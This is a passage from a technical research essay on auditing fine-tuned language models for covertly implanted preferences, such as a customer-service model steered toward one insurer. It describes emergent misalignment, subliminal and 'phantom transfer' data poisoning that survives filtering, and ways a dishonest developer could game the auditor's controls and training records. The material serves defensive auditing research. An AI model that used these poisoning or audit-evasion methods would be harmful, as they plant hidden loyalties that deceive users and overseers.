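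The low run scored 35.6 on logic, while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. It also omitted the requested final answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. However, all three runs reasoned in Greek, with median reasoning lengths between 132 and 152 words. Altaf's second seeds likewise barely affected the stable rank of the weight changes. The spread depends as much on what the auditor measures as on the recipe, so the spread of a different statistic in another study would be of little use.

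The seed can even decide whether training collapses. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to classify reviews as positive or negative, using 10,000 reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. The same recipe gave 95.7% accuracy with one seed, 83.5% with another and 27.2% with a third, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. With clean labels, the same three seeds gave between 94.0% and 94.5%. The paper attributes the difference to this much noise putting training close to a tipping point, where the starting values and example order decide whether it collapses.

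The study's main table, which uses a fourth seed, seems to show the same effect. Llama-2 scored 91.6% with 20% of the labels flipped and 95.1% with 30% flipped. More wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so the difference is probably due to chance.

Models trained on clean labels with different seeds also had similar internal representations. They scored at least 0.890 against each other on CKA, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same texts internally, with 1 meaning identical arrangements. Models trained on the flipped labels scored 0.11 to 0.42 against clean ones. Even with high CKA, two clean models could differ by a small, consistent shift, which might be enough for a probe to tell them apart.

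A retailer's data could have a tipping point too. If half the staff send undecided customers to one insurer and half to another, the conversations contradict each other much as flipped labels do, and different training runs might produce models that favor different insurers.

### Political preferences

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* described the effect of seeds on biases and other measures of behaviour as largely unexplored in 2025. Among later studies, the closest to an audit for favouritism is by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, who trained models on survey answers from two groups in varying proportions. For political party, they used 200 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers. The score was

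agreement = D / (D + R),

where D and R are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the Democratic and Republican majority answers. A model with no preference scores 0.5.

They repeated the training with three seeds, which changed the adapter's starting values, the order of the data and the sampling during reinforcement learning. The standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Supervised fine-tuning gave a Llama model with eight billion parameters a score of 0.51 with an evenly mixed training set and 0.72 when 60% of the examples had Democratic answers. The gap of 0.21 is about 17 times the smallest standard deviation but less than three times the largest. An auditor with 19 controls from the even mixture would almost certainly notice the extra Democratic answers if the standard deviation were 0.012, but would miss them about one time in five if it were 0.076.

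This test was easier than a real audit, because the training covered the same questions as the evaluation, in different words, and nearly all of the training data was opinions. The mixture had a smaller effect on questions that the training did not cover. A few hundred undeclared conversations among 40,000 would probably have an even smaller effect.

A preference can also vary very little between models from one recipe. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to change how strongly it prefers one grammatical construction. Across five seeds, the preference changed by −0.02 to +0.06 in the control runs. In the runs meant to strengthen it, the preference rose by 0.66 to 0.84, more than 20 control standard deviations higher. The spread was about twice as large in the altered models as in the controls (0.07 against 0.03), so a calculation that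 assumes an implant shifts every model by the same amount may be slightly wrong.

In two of the experiments, one meant to strengthen the preference and one meant to weaken it, the five seeds also rank in the same order by how much they changed it. Five seeds have 120 possible orders, so the match is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps some seeds produce an order of examples from which the model learns more. If so, a control trained with the developer's own seed could learn more or less than usual partly for the same reason the suspect model did, and the auditor should report it separately from the controls with fresh seeds.

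Models trained from one recipe may differ more in the company names they produce than in their grammar. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions agreed earlier in training and more reliably for common words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. A small insurer's name is both rare and a content word. The study covered pretraining, so it gives a reason to expect the same pattern after fine-tuning but doesn't establish it.

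### Misalignment that appears with one seed and not another

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express a wish to harm people. Emergent misalignment resembles an implanted preference in that the model acquires a disposition that no training example shows directly.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with two seeds each. For every seed, they trained one model on insecure code and one on secure code, then had another model grade the answers to 240 prompts for alignment from 0 to 10. The effect is how far the insecure model scores below the secure one. It was statistically significant with both seeds for two of the 12 models, and with only one seed for three others.

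| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

A researcher who used only one seed would have reported either two susceptible models or five, depending on the seed. The second seed gave the larger effect in all five rows. If each row's order were a coin toss, one seed or the other would lead in every row only once in 16 times. The second seed could be another lucky seed, but the table lists only models with a significant effect, and that selection could distort the pattern.

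The seed also affected when the misalignment appeared. Qwen3-235B was still indistinguishable from its secure counterpart at step 24 of 40 with the first seed, but only up to step 12 with the second. If Schreiber and Goldstein had stopped both runs at step 20, they would probably have found the effect only with the second seed. Controls trained from an innocent recipe could therefore disagree sharply if training stops while a side effect is emerging.

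### Runs with reinforcement learning

The published figures do not settle whether models trained from one recipe differ more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. One might expect them to, because in reinforcement learning chance also affects what the model learns from. The three studies below all measured task performance, and two used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average.

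*WinDOM* ran GRPO three times from byte-identical copies of one checkpoint. Accuracy varied between seeds by 0.9 points on its own test and by 0.4 and 0.6 points on two others. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six sets of mostly mathematical problems, but their scores on one set ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%. Averaging hides some of the variation, and a question about a single company is more like one of the six sets than like the average. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 points. These figures come from different tasks and models, so the auditor has no reason to assume a narrow or a wide spread.

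*What Broke & Why* also warns against using the wrong standard deviation, such as that of one run's score across its saved checkpoints. An auditor with only one control can't use its checkpoints as a substitute for more controls, because they all share the chance effects of that run.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest how reinforcement learning could preserve an accidental preference. They gave one model a strong Republican preference by supervised fine-tuning, then applied GRPO with training data that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers. The model kept its Republican preference every time. GRPO learns from differences between a model's own answers, and Liu and colleagues point out that the signal weakens when most of those answers are the same. A model whose seed leads it to favour one insurer early in a run might similarly stop producing answers that favour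 the others. Nobody appears to have tested this with repeated seeds.

### The same implant against narrow and wide controls

An example shows how much the spread matters. Suppose an implant adds 40 recommendations per 1,000 chats, and two retailers use different recipes whose controls both average 75 recommendations. The first recipe gives the 19 invented scores from earlier, which range from 38 to 139 with a standard deviation of 27. The second gives scores from 63 to 96, with a standard deviation of 9.

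An implant might raise a suspect model's score from an average 75 to 115. Two of the first recipe's controls score higher than 115, so p = 3/20 = 0.15 and the auditor does not reject the null hypothesis. No control from the second recipe scores above 96, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. The suspect's score also varies by chance from one training run to another. If scores follow a bell curve, the suspect outscores all 19 controls in about 38% of audits under the first recipe and 99% under the second.

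These spreads are 2.7 and 0.9 percentage points, both within the range that researchers have measured for other behaviours. If the standard deviation were 4 points, as in Fraser and colleagues' widest case, even 80 extra recommendations would be only two standard deviations, and audits would detect them 56% of the time.

Training more controls can't remove the seed-to-seed variation in the suspect model's score. *What Broke & Why* calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers need 16 seeds per recipe to detect a 5-point improvement and about 99 to detect a 2-point one. They can detect such small differences because averaging over many seeds reduces the variation in both recipes' scores. An auditor can average over the controls but has only one suspect model to score.

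### When a few runs land far from the rest

Real scores may not follow a bell curve. Suppose that the retailer's staff contradict each other about insurers, and that each training run has a one in ten chance of producing a model that recommends the insurer under investigation in about 300 chats. The other runs produce models that recommend it in about 75, with a standard deviation of 9. With 19 controls, the chance that at least one scores around 300 is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86%. When that happens, a suspect from the main group with an implant that adds 40 recommendations scores only about 115, so it can't outscore every control, however closely the other controls agree.

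In the remaining 14% of audits, no control falls in the second group. An innocent suspect that happened to favour the insurer would then lie 25 standard deviations above the controls' average. An auditor who fitted a bell curve would call this practically impossible, but the rank formula gives p = 0.05. The rank test still gives a false alarm in only 5% of audits of innocent developers. Almost nine in ten of those false alarms would involve models that do strongly favour the insurer, which customers might want to know even though nobody intended it.

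A milder skew has a similar effect. If most controls score close together and a few score much higher, those few set the threshold for the suspect. Searching 500 names makes this worse. If each name had a 1% chance of jumping in any run, nearly every innocent model would have at least one unusual name, and an implant would have to stand out from these chance jumps. The auditor can reduce the problem by choosing a statistic without such jumps. A few trial runs on the declared data would help to find one, but they could miss a jump that happens in one run in 50.

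Runs that collapse to a low score cause a different problem, because developers don't release them. Suppose a third of runs produce a model that garbles its answers and rarely recommends anyone. The retailer's contractor would have discarded such a model and trained another. If the auditor keeps the garbled controls, about six of the 19 will score low, and a suspect model with no implanted preference will rank first about 7.5% of the time. The auditor should apply the developer's quality check to every control and replace those that fail, without looking at their scores for the insurer.

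## What happens when the declared recipe is incomplete or wrong

An honest developer can fail the test by forgetting to declare some of the training data. Suppose the retailer's contractor also trained the model on the help pages of an insurance comparison site and left them off the list. If those pages add 54 recommendations per 1,000 chats, twice the standard deviation of the invented controls, an innocent suspect outscores all 19 controls in 56% of audits instead of 5%. With thousands of controls and the same 5% threshold, the rate rises to about 64%, because the test becomes better at detecting the effect of the undeclared pages.

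### What honest developers leave out

The retailer may have bought call transcripts under a licence that forbids passing them on, or may hold customer records that it cannot legally share. The developer can tell the auditor that such data exists, but training a control requires the data itself. For checking training records, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer first disclose only hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes, and then supply the files on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. The auditor could train controls on the same cluster and take away only the scores.

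Developers can easily forget to include user feedback in the declared recipe because it arrives after they have assembled the data. If customers give a thumbs-up to answers naming an insurer that pays quickly, and the developer trains on those ratings, the model will name that insurer more often without anyone intending it. By the time of the audit, the retailer may have deleted the ratings under its own privacy rules. The auditor can then ask to test the checkpoint saved just before the feedback stage, but this leaves the last stage of training unaudited.

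A reinforcement-learning environment consists of the tasks, the program in which the model acts, and the grader that scores it. If the grader was a commercial language model that its provider has since updated, the developer's code will now give different scores. A similar problem can arise with a teacher, a model whose answers another model learns from. If the developer saved the teacher's answers, they are part of the data. If the teacher answered during training and its provider has since withdrawn it, the auditor needs a replacement, which will have different tendencies. For example, one model invented a character called Dr. Elena Rodriguez and put her into thousands of training documents, and a different model would probably have invented somebody else.

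Some developers also merge several fine-tunes by averaging their weights. For m runs from the same checkpoint, the size of the merged weight change satisfies

‖(ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_m) / m‖ ≤ (‖ΔW₁‖ + … + ‖ΔW_m‖) / m,

and it is usually well below this limit, because averaging cancels much of what differs between seeds. An auditor who doesn't know about the merge would find a suspect that had moved oddly little from its starting checkpoint. If the contractor merged in a model trained for another client, the suspect would also pick up some of that model's preferences. The auditor has to build each control by merging the same number of runs.

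A single missing setting can matter. In Altaf's first fine-tunes, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, because the training program stored them in a 16-bit format that rounds small updates away. When Altaf stored the weights in 32 bits, at most one in about 100,000 stayed the same. A recipe that gives the data, learning rate and number of steps but not the storage format would describe both kinds of run.

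### The best of several runs

A developer who releases the best of several models can make an innocent suspect rank high. This happens more often when the developer's criterion for choosing the best model closely follows the auditor's statistic. For example, the contractor might have trained ten models and released the one that closed the most sales in test chats.

In the extreme case, sales depend only on how readily a model recommends the insurer, so the released model has the highest recommendation count of the contractor's ten. Those ten models and the auditor's 19 controls were all trained from the same recipe. The released model ranks above every control whenever one of the contractor's ten has the highest count of all 29, which happens with probability 10/29, or 34%. The table gives this case and two weaker ones, assuming that recommendation counts follow a bell curve with the invented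 average of 75 and standard deviation of 27.

| Correlation between sales and recommendations | Average score of the released model | Chance that it outscores 19 ordinary controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 96 | 15% |
| 1 | 117 | 34% |

Choosing each control by the contractor's rule removes the advantage but requires 190 runs. If the contractor instead chose among ten checkpoints saved during one run, the same correction needs no extra training, because each control run also produces ten checkpoints.

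Sometimes the auditor can't copy the selection rule, for example because the contractor's staff chatted with the ten models and picked their favourite. The auditor can then use a worst-case calculation that requires knowing only the number of runs, m. Under any rule, the chosen suspect can outscore all N ordinary controls only if at least one of the m runs does, which has probability m/(m + N). Keeping this at 5% takes N = 19m controls, again 190 for ten runs. The disadvantage is that the suspect must outscore all 190 ordinary models, which is harder than outscoring 19 selected ones if the rule had little to do with insurers.

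A seed commitment like the one Choi and colleagues propose does not prevent this selection by itself, because they compute the seed from the data and a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. They allow this choice so that developers can experiment with several seeds. To prevent the selection, the developer would also have to fix that number in advance.

### The wrong starting checkpoint

A developer can also publish everything and still point the auditor to the wrong starting checkpoint, as in the OLMo 2 1B mismatch that Altaf found. The cosine similarity between two sets of weights is

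cos = Σ wᵢvᵢ / (‖w‖ ‖v‖),

which is close to 1 for a model and a light fine-tune of it, and close to 0 for two models trained from separate random starting values. Altaf compared the released fine-tuned checkpoint with the main revision of the released base model, the obvious candidate for its parent, and got 0.00 over all 112 weight matrices.

The stable rank of the difference was still 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real fine-tuning update and well below the 0.336 of random noise. An auditor who went straight to the diff would have had no reason to doubt the checkpoint, and would have trained every control from a different starting model than the suspect's.

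The likely parent was in the same release, but on a separate branch. The base model's developers ran mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, three times and published the checkpoints. The last checkpoint of the third run has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.991 for the first two runs, which the model's documentation describes as exploratory. The documentation does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf has not confirmed its cause with the maintainers.

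The gap between 0.995 and 0.991 is small, so an auditor could easily pick one of the exploratory runs by mistake. The auditor should compute the cosine with every published checkpoint, which takes almost no computing power, and ask the developer about any close runner-up. The correct parent can also have a low cosine. The mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5 have cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 with their base models, because their developers trained them on far more data than an ordinary fine-tune uses.

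### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

A developer who shuffles a model's hidden units before release also makes the cosine useless. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for this situation. A layer's hidden units are interchangeable before training because the program draws each unit's starting values in the same way, and ordinary training rules treat the units alike. So if two models started from separate random values, unit 5 in one has no special connection with unit 5 in the other.

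Zhu and colleagues' first test pairs the units of two models one to one by similarity and measures how close this pairing is to the original numbering. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle, so the test gives an exact p-value without retraining. They tried it on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and obtained very small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of these models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the amount in Llama 2's own training.

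Shuffling a model's hidden units defeats the first test, but the second is designed to work even after shuffling. In most current language models, each hidden unit of the relevant kind combines two values, and anyone who shuffles the units has to move both together. The second test matches the units of two models twice, once by each value, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It does not give exact p-values, but its results behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs of models and were almost zero for every related pair. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B became the layers of Llama 3.2 3B.

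Either test should reject the main revision of OLMo 2 1B as the fine-tuned model's parent, but neither could distinguish between the three mid-training runs, which evidently share an initialisation. Zhu and colleagues also count a model trained on another model's answers as independent of that model, so the tests would not detect an undeclared teacher.

A model's outputs also carry traces of its ancestry. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues use the fact that a model memorizes the last texts it trained on slightly better than the first. They measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each text from a known training run and correlate those probabilities with the order of the texts. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, a model that does not descend from the run should show no correlation. The p-value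 was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes of the open Pythia and OLMo models.

This test needs the training texts in their exact order, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that it also applies to a single phase of training. An auditor could use it on the declared fine-tuning data to check whether the suspect model trained on those conversations in the declared order. The test would not show whether the model also trained on other conversations.

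### Checking the training record

To find undeclared data, the auditor needs a record of the training itself, and the simplest kind is a signed statement. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes one that lists the versions of the data and code, the software, the settings, the seeds and a fingerprint of the logs, and ties them to a fingerprint of the released model file. The developer cannot quietly revise such a statement later or attach it to a different model, but the signature does not show that the statement was true in the first place. The link to the model file matters because the model that an auditor examined may not be the one that customers use. In a rough research note, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the author suspects that frontier AI companies cannot yet reliably stop someone from swapping a deployed model for another.

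*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a more detailed ledger. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer records the documents the model saw and a fingerprint of its weights, and links each entry to the previous one so that later changes can be detected. An auditor can check the links, the data fingerprint, the starting and final weights, and whether the evaluation results agree with the entries. These checks would have caught the OLMo mismatch, provided the ledger named the right starting weights. They would not catch a contractor who made false entries during training.

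Choi and colleagues try to catch false entries by checking a training transcript, which consists of the data in order, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. A model temporarily memorises the data it has just trained on, so the auditor can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the texts listed just before it in the transcript. This test reveals skipped data, invented checkpoints and transcripts spliced together from two runs, using about 1.3% of the original training compute. It cannot reveal extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test.

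One way to detect extra data is to find stretches of training in which the weights moved too far, and then retrain those stretches. In a small model, this exposed the addition of 5% undeclared GitHub text, or 50% more text of the same kind as the declared data, to one of 18 stretches. The method's developers say it would miss a modest amount of data added to a few stretches, and that it does not cover reinforcement learning or small additions such as a backdoor. The contractor's few hundred undeclared conversations would probably go unnoticed.

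Hardware noise makes every rerun of a fine-tune produce slightly different weights. Without that noise, an auditor could detect even one extra conversation in the training data by rerunning the whole fine-tune and comparing the weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the noise in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. In their method, the developer trains at higher precision than the final weights need, rounds after each intermediate calculation, and logs the direction of rounding in close cases. An auditor who follows the log while rerunning the training gets identical weights, even on a different type of processor.

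If the final weights still differ, the developer and the auditor compare fingerprints of the weights from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Twelve comparisons are enough to find the exact step, among 2,500, where the runs diverged. Srivastava and colleagues showed this for fine-tuning GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. The developer has to train in this slower way from the start, and the auditor has to repeat the entire run.

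Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check a random sample of steps instead. Their system writes a signed record of every update, containing fingerprints of the weights before, the data, and the weights after. It then replays a random share of the updates, 1% in their experiments, to check that the declared data and training program really lead from the first set of weights to the second. If the developer falsified k records and the system replays a share p of them, the chance of catching at least one is

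1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose the contractor added 400 undeclared conversations, one to each of 400 updates. A 1% replay rate would detect them 98% of the time. If the contractor packed the conversations into 25 updates, a 1% rate would detect them only 22% of the time, and a 10% rate 93% of the time. Liu and Sharma spread their undeclared data evenly over training, so their near-certain detection rates apply to the easier case. A fine-tune is short enough for an auditor to insist on a high replay rate.

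Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to two billion parameters. It slowed training by at most 19% in the two-billion-parameter run. In their comparison, it caught added data that the method of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect. Its practical version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge it, but a determined attacker would presumably try that first.

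The table applies four of these checks to three ways in which the contractor's recipe might be wrong.

| Check | Wrong starting checkpoint | 400 undeclared conversations | Nine discarded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence test (Zhu and colleagues) | Catches it if the two models have separate initialisations | Misses them | Misses them |
| Training transcript (Choi and colleagues) | Catches it if the auditor retrains the first stretch | Probably misses them | Misses them |
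| Exact replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | Catches it | Catches them | Misses them |
| Random replay (Liu and Sharma) | Catches it | Depends on how many updates they touched | Misses them |

None of the four methods reveals discarded runs, because even a perfect record of one run does not show how many others there were. The two replay methods also work only if the developer set them up before training. *AI Integrity* recommends auditable records of which data developers used and where it came from, but describes this defence as significantly underdeveloped. Most auditors will therefore have to find omissions by asking the developer.

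### Questions and a second round

After a rejection, the auditor should ask the developer for everything the recipe left out before saying which company or measurement caused the rejection. A developer who knows that the insurer stood out can invent an explanation about insurers, but an honest one will remember the comparison site if the auditor asks about every data source. The auditor should also ask about the number of runs, merges, feedback, graders, teachers, and the format of the stored weights.

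Ordinary training logs can help check the declared recipe. If the contractor declared one pass over 40,000 conversations in batches of 16, training should have taken 2,500 steps. If the log has 2,525 steps, the extra 25 are enough to train on 400 more conversations.

The auditor can also train controls that each omit one declared source. Suppose the recipe contains customer chats, product manuals and staff answers to insurance questions, and controls trained without the staff answers recommend the insurer 30 times on average instead of 75. The count then depends heavily on a fairly small amount of insurance text, so a forgotten batch of similar text could plausibly explain a high score. If no omission changes the count much, the auditor has less reason to expect that a forgotten source of ordinary size would change it.

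These comparisons are imprecise. With a standard deviation of 27, the difference between the average of five such controls and the average of the 19 full ones has a standard error of about 14, so a source has to move the count by around 30 to stand out. Leaving out data also shortens training unless the auditor repeats the remaining data, and either choice may affect the result. These controls do not belong in the null distribution, since they do not follow the declared recipe.

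In the second round, the auditor keeps the same statistic and threshold. If the suspect model falls within the range of controls trained from the corrected recipe, the auditor should train a few more controls without the newly declared source. Disclosed data can itself plant a preference, so if the suspect falls within the range only when the controls include that source, the auditor knows to read that source's files closely.

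If the developer insists that nothing is missing, training 19 more controls from the unchanged recipe is a weak check. A suspect model with no implanted preference that outscored the first 19 controls by luck will also outscore the next 19 about half the time (20 times in 39).

### A developer who keeps amending the recipe

A dishonest developer could respond to every rejection with another correction until the suspect fits, which can happen by luck alone. Suppose the suspect has an implanted preference and scores 140, and the developer keeps declaring trivial changes that have no effect on the controls. Each new set of 19 controls has a 14% chance of containing one that scores at least 140, so after five rounds the chance that at least one set did is 54%. The auditor can prevent this by pooling controls whenever a correction makes no difference to the scores. With all 95 controls in one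 test, the auditor would reject the recipe about 99% of the time.

If a correction to the recipe raises the controls' scores, it must include something that makes models favour the insurer. Because the auditor trains the controls, the developer has to hand over this data rather than just claim that it exists. This helps the auditor, who at first faced a hidden preference and now has the files that produce it.

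However, the files may look innocent. Choi and colleagues describe attackers who know a model's current weights and construct examples that push them in a chosen direction. Fresh seeds should weaken this attack, because they change the order of the examples and therefore the model's weights when it trains on each one. Fresh seeds may not stop data like the lists of numbers that gave one model a love of cats, since nothing suggests that such lists work in only one order. Forethought's note treats finding innocent-looking data that reproduces a secret loyalty as an open research question.

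The developer could also make the audit require too much compute. A developer who claims to have picked the best of 50 runs raises the number of control runs from 19 to 950 without handing over any data. The auditor should accept this claim only with evidence, such as the logs and weights of the other 49 models. This will sometimes be unfair to an honest developer who deleted them, but storing 49 low-rank adapters takes few resources compared with training 950 models.

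The best protection is for the developer to deposit fingerprints of the data, the code, the starting checkpoint and the logs of every run before the audit begins, so that the auditor can reject any correction to the recipe that does not match them. Without these fingerprints, the auditor should announce a limit on corrections in advance, perhaps two, and publish the scores from every round. If the suspect model still scores outside the range of the controls once the limit is reached, the auditor can report that the developer has failed to account for how the model treats the insurer. A customer can act on that finding even without proof of intent.

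## When the declared data itself carries the preference

A dishonest contractor could also pass the test by declaring all of its training data. If the files the auditor receives include the conversations that steer customers to the insurer, every control model trained on them will learn the preference too.

If these conversations add 80 recommendations per 1,000 chats to every model, the 19 invented controls from earlier score between 118 and 219, with an average of 155, and the suspect scores 160. Seven controls score higher than the suspect, so p = 8/20 = 0.40 and the auditor does not reject the null hypothesis. Training 1,000 controls would not help, because the suspect is a typical product of the recipe. But a comparison with the starting checkpoint would have shown a roughly fivefold rise, from 30 recommendations per 1,000 chats to 160.

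In this crude version, the auditor can still catch the contractor by searching the files for the insurer's name. A more careful attacker would want data that plants the preference without mentioning the insurer, and experiments have shown that such data exists.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In a 2025 study, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the animal. A second model, the student, trained on the lists and came to prefer the same animal. The effect nearly vanished when the student came from a different model family.

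Cloud and colleagues explain this by the weights that teacher and student start from. In simplified form, let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the preference. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

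step = η JᵀJΔ,

and the overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

Imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the prompts are about, and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from unrelated weights, Δ has no particular meaning there, and we can't use the argument to predict anything.

This weakens the baseline because controls must start from the suspect's checkpoint. If the suspect shares its starting weights with the teacher, every control does too.

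In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared start matters. They used small open models, mostly with 160 million parameters, whose pretraining runs differ in known ways. For each pair of models, they trained many students on a biased teacher's numbers, using various settings, and control students on the unbiased model's numbers. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did. In each row of the table, chance alone would rarely give more than about 5% of students this result.

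| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore happens but is usually weak, at least for numbers. But when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its written text, the preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

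Others have found no transfer between unrelated models, or argue that there can't be any. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need the same internal structures linking a bias to a pattern in the numbers, and so the same initial weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and the reverse, for three animals, and none of the six students clearly gained a preference. The disagreement may be mostly about how strong the transfer is. Tang and colleagues' strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language.

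Reading individual examples is unlikely to reveal such data, because the signal can lie in the statistics of the whole set. Tang and colleagues measured how often the biased teacher began a list with each number, then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random in those proportions. Training on these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

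### Phantom Transfer

A retailer is unlikely to train a customer-service model on lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar effect with ordinary questions and answers. They had a teacher model write short answers to Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, while privately instructing it to love one of four entities: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the entity. The remaining data looks like a data set for teaching a model to be brief.

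Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 as students on this data. To measure the preference, they asked 50 variants of "Name your favourite" followed by a category such as religion or president. In the 16 runs with data from a Gemma teacher, the students named the planted entity in 51% of answers on average. With data from a GPT-4.1 teacher, the average was 37%, because that data did not give the students any preference for Stalin. Draganov and colleagues report 51% as the average of all 32 runs, but their results average 44%. Students trained on answers written without the private instruction named the entity at most 2% of the time.

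The effect hardly depended on a shared starting model. Data from the Gemma teacher worked on GPT-4.1 as well as on Gemma. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different model families learn similar associations between subtle wording and particular entities during pretraining, so data from one family can influence another. They have not identified the wording responsible.

They also tried to clean the data. One filter was a language model that they had told about the attack and its target entity. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and students trained on the rest still named the entity in 48% of answers on average. The average was 36% when another model rewrote every answer, and 56% when a random tenth of the examples was removed.

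A classifier trained on labelled examples of the same poison did little better. Filtering with it stopped the attack for Stalin, but students still gave the planted answer 34% to 56% of the time for the other three entities.

The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not on their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so a few hundred such answers among the retailer's 40,000 might do little. The greater danger is a contractor who writes or rewrites most of the answers with its own model. Draganov and colleagues also ran nearly every condition only once, so nobody knows how much the planted preference varies between seeds. If it took hold in some training runs and not in others, the controls would vary widely, which would also make the suspect model hard to detect.

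### Monitoring the declared data

Data that shows the unwanted behaviour openly is much easier to find. Lamerton and Roger tested this with the loyalty that encourages political violence on behalf of one politician. They mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary chat at three fractions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mix. The models acted on the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of matching conversations, with no clear decline as the fraction fell. By design, each model saw roughly the same number of poisoned examples, with more ordinary chat at the lower fractions.

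For each mix, they drew 100 random conversations and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each was as training data. The prompt did not mention loyalties or politicians.

| Poisoned fraction | Expected poisoned conversations in 100 | Rated 5 out of 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
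| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are poisoned. With so few flags, a 95% interval for the last figure runs from about 6% to 79%, so the decline could be noise. But we should expect some decline, because the monitor wrongly flagged two ordinary conversations in every sample while the number of poisoned ones it could find shrank.

Over the three samples, it caught about 40% of the poisoned conversations and wrongly flagged about 2% of the ordinary ones. At the same rates, it would flag about 1,000 of the retailer's 40,000 conversations, including 160 of the 400 poisoned ones. A person could read the flagged conversations in a few days and would soon notice the insurer's name. Lamerton and Roger similarly argue that one correct flag is enough to start an investigation.

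However, a conversation that recommends an insurer is not alarming by itself, unlike one that encourages political violence. The auditor would need to have the monitor check for favouritism towards companies, and honest recommendations would then cause many more false flags. Lamerton and Roger also warn that subliminal methods may evade monitoring altogether, and the failed filters in *Phantom Transfer* suggest that they are right.

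### Comparing the controls with the starting checkpoint

The auditor can recover some of what the rank test misses by measuring how far the controls moved from the checkpoint. In the example, the 19 controls and the suspect average 155 recommendations, up from the checkpoint's 30. A diff of the suspect alone could not separate the recipe's effect from that of a lucky seed, but the average of 20 models has a standard error of only about 6, so the auditor can be sure that the recipe caused the rise.

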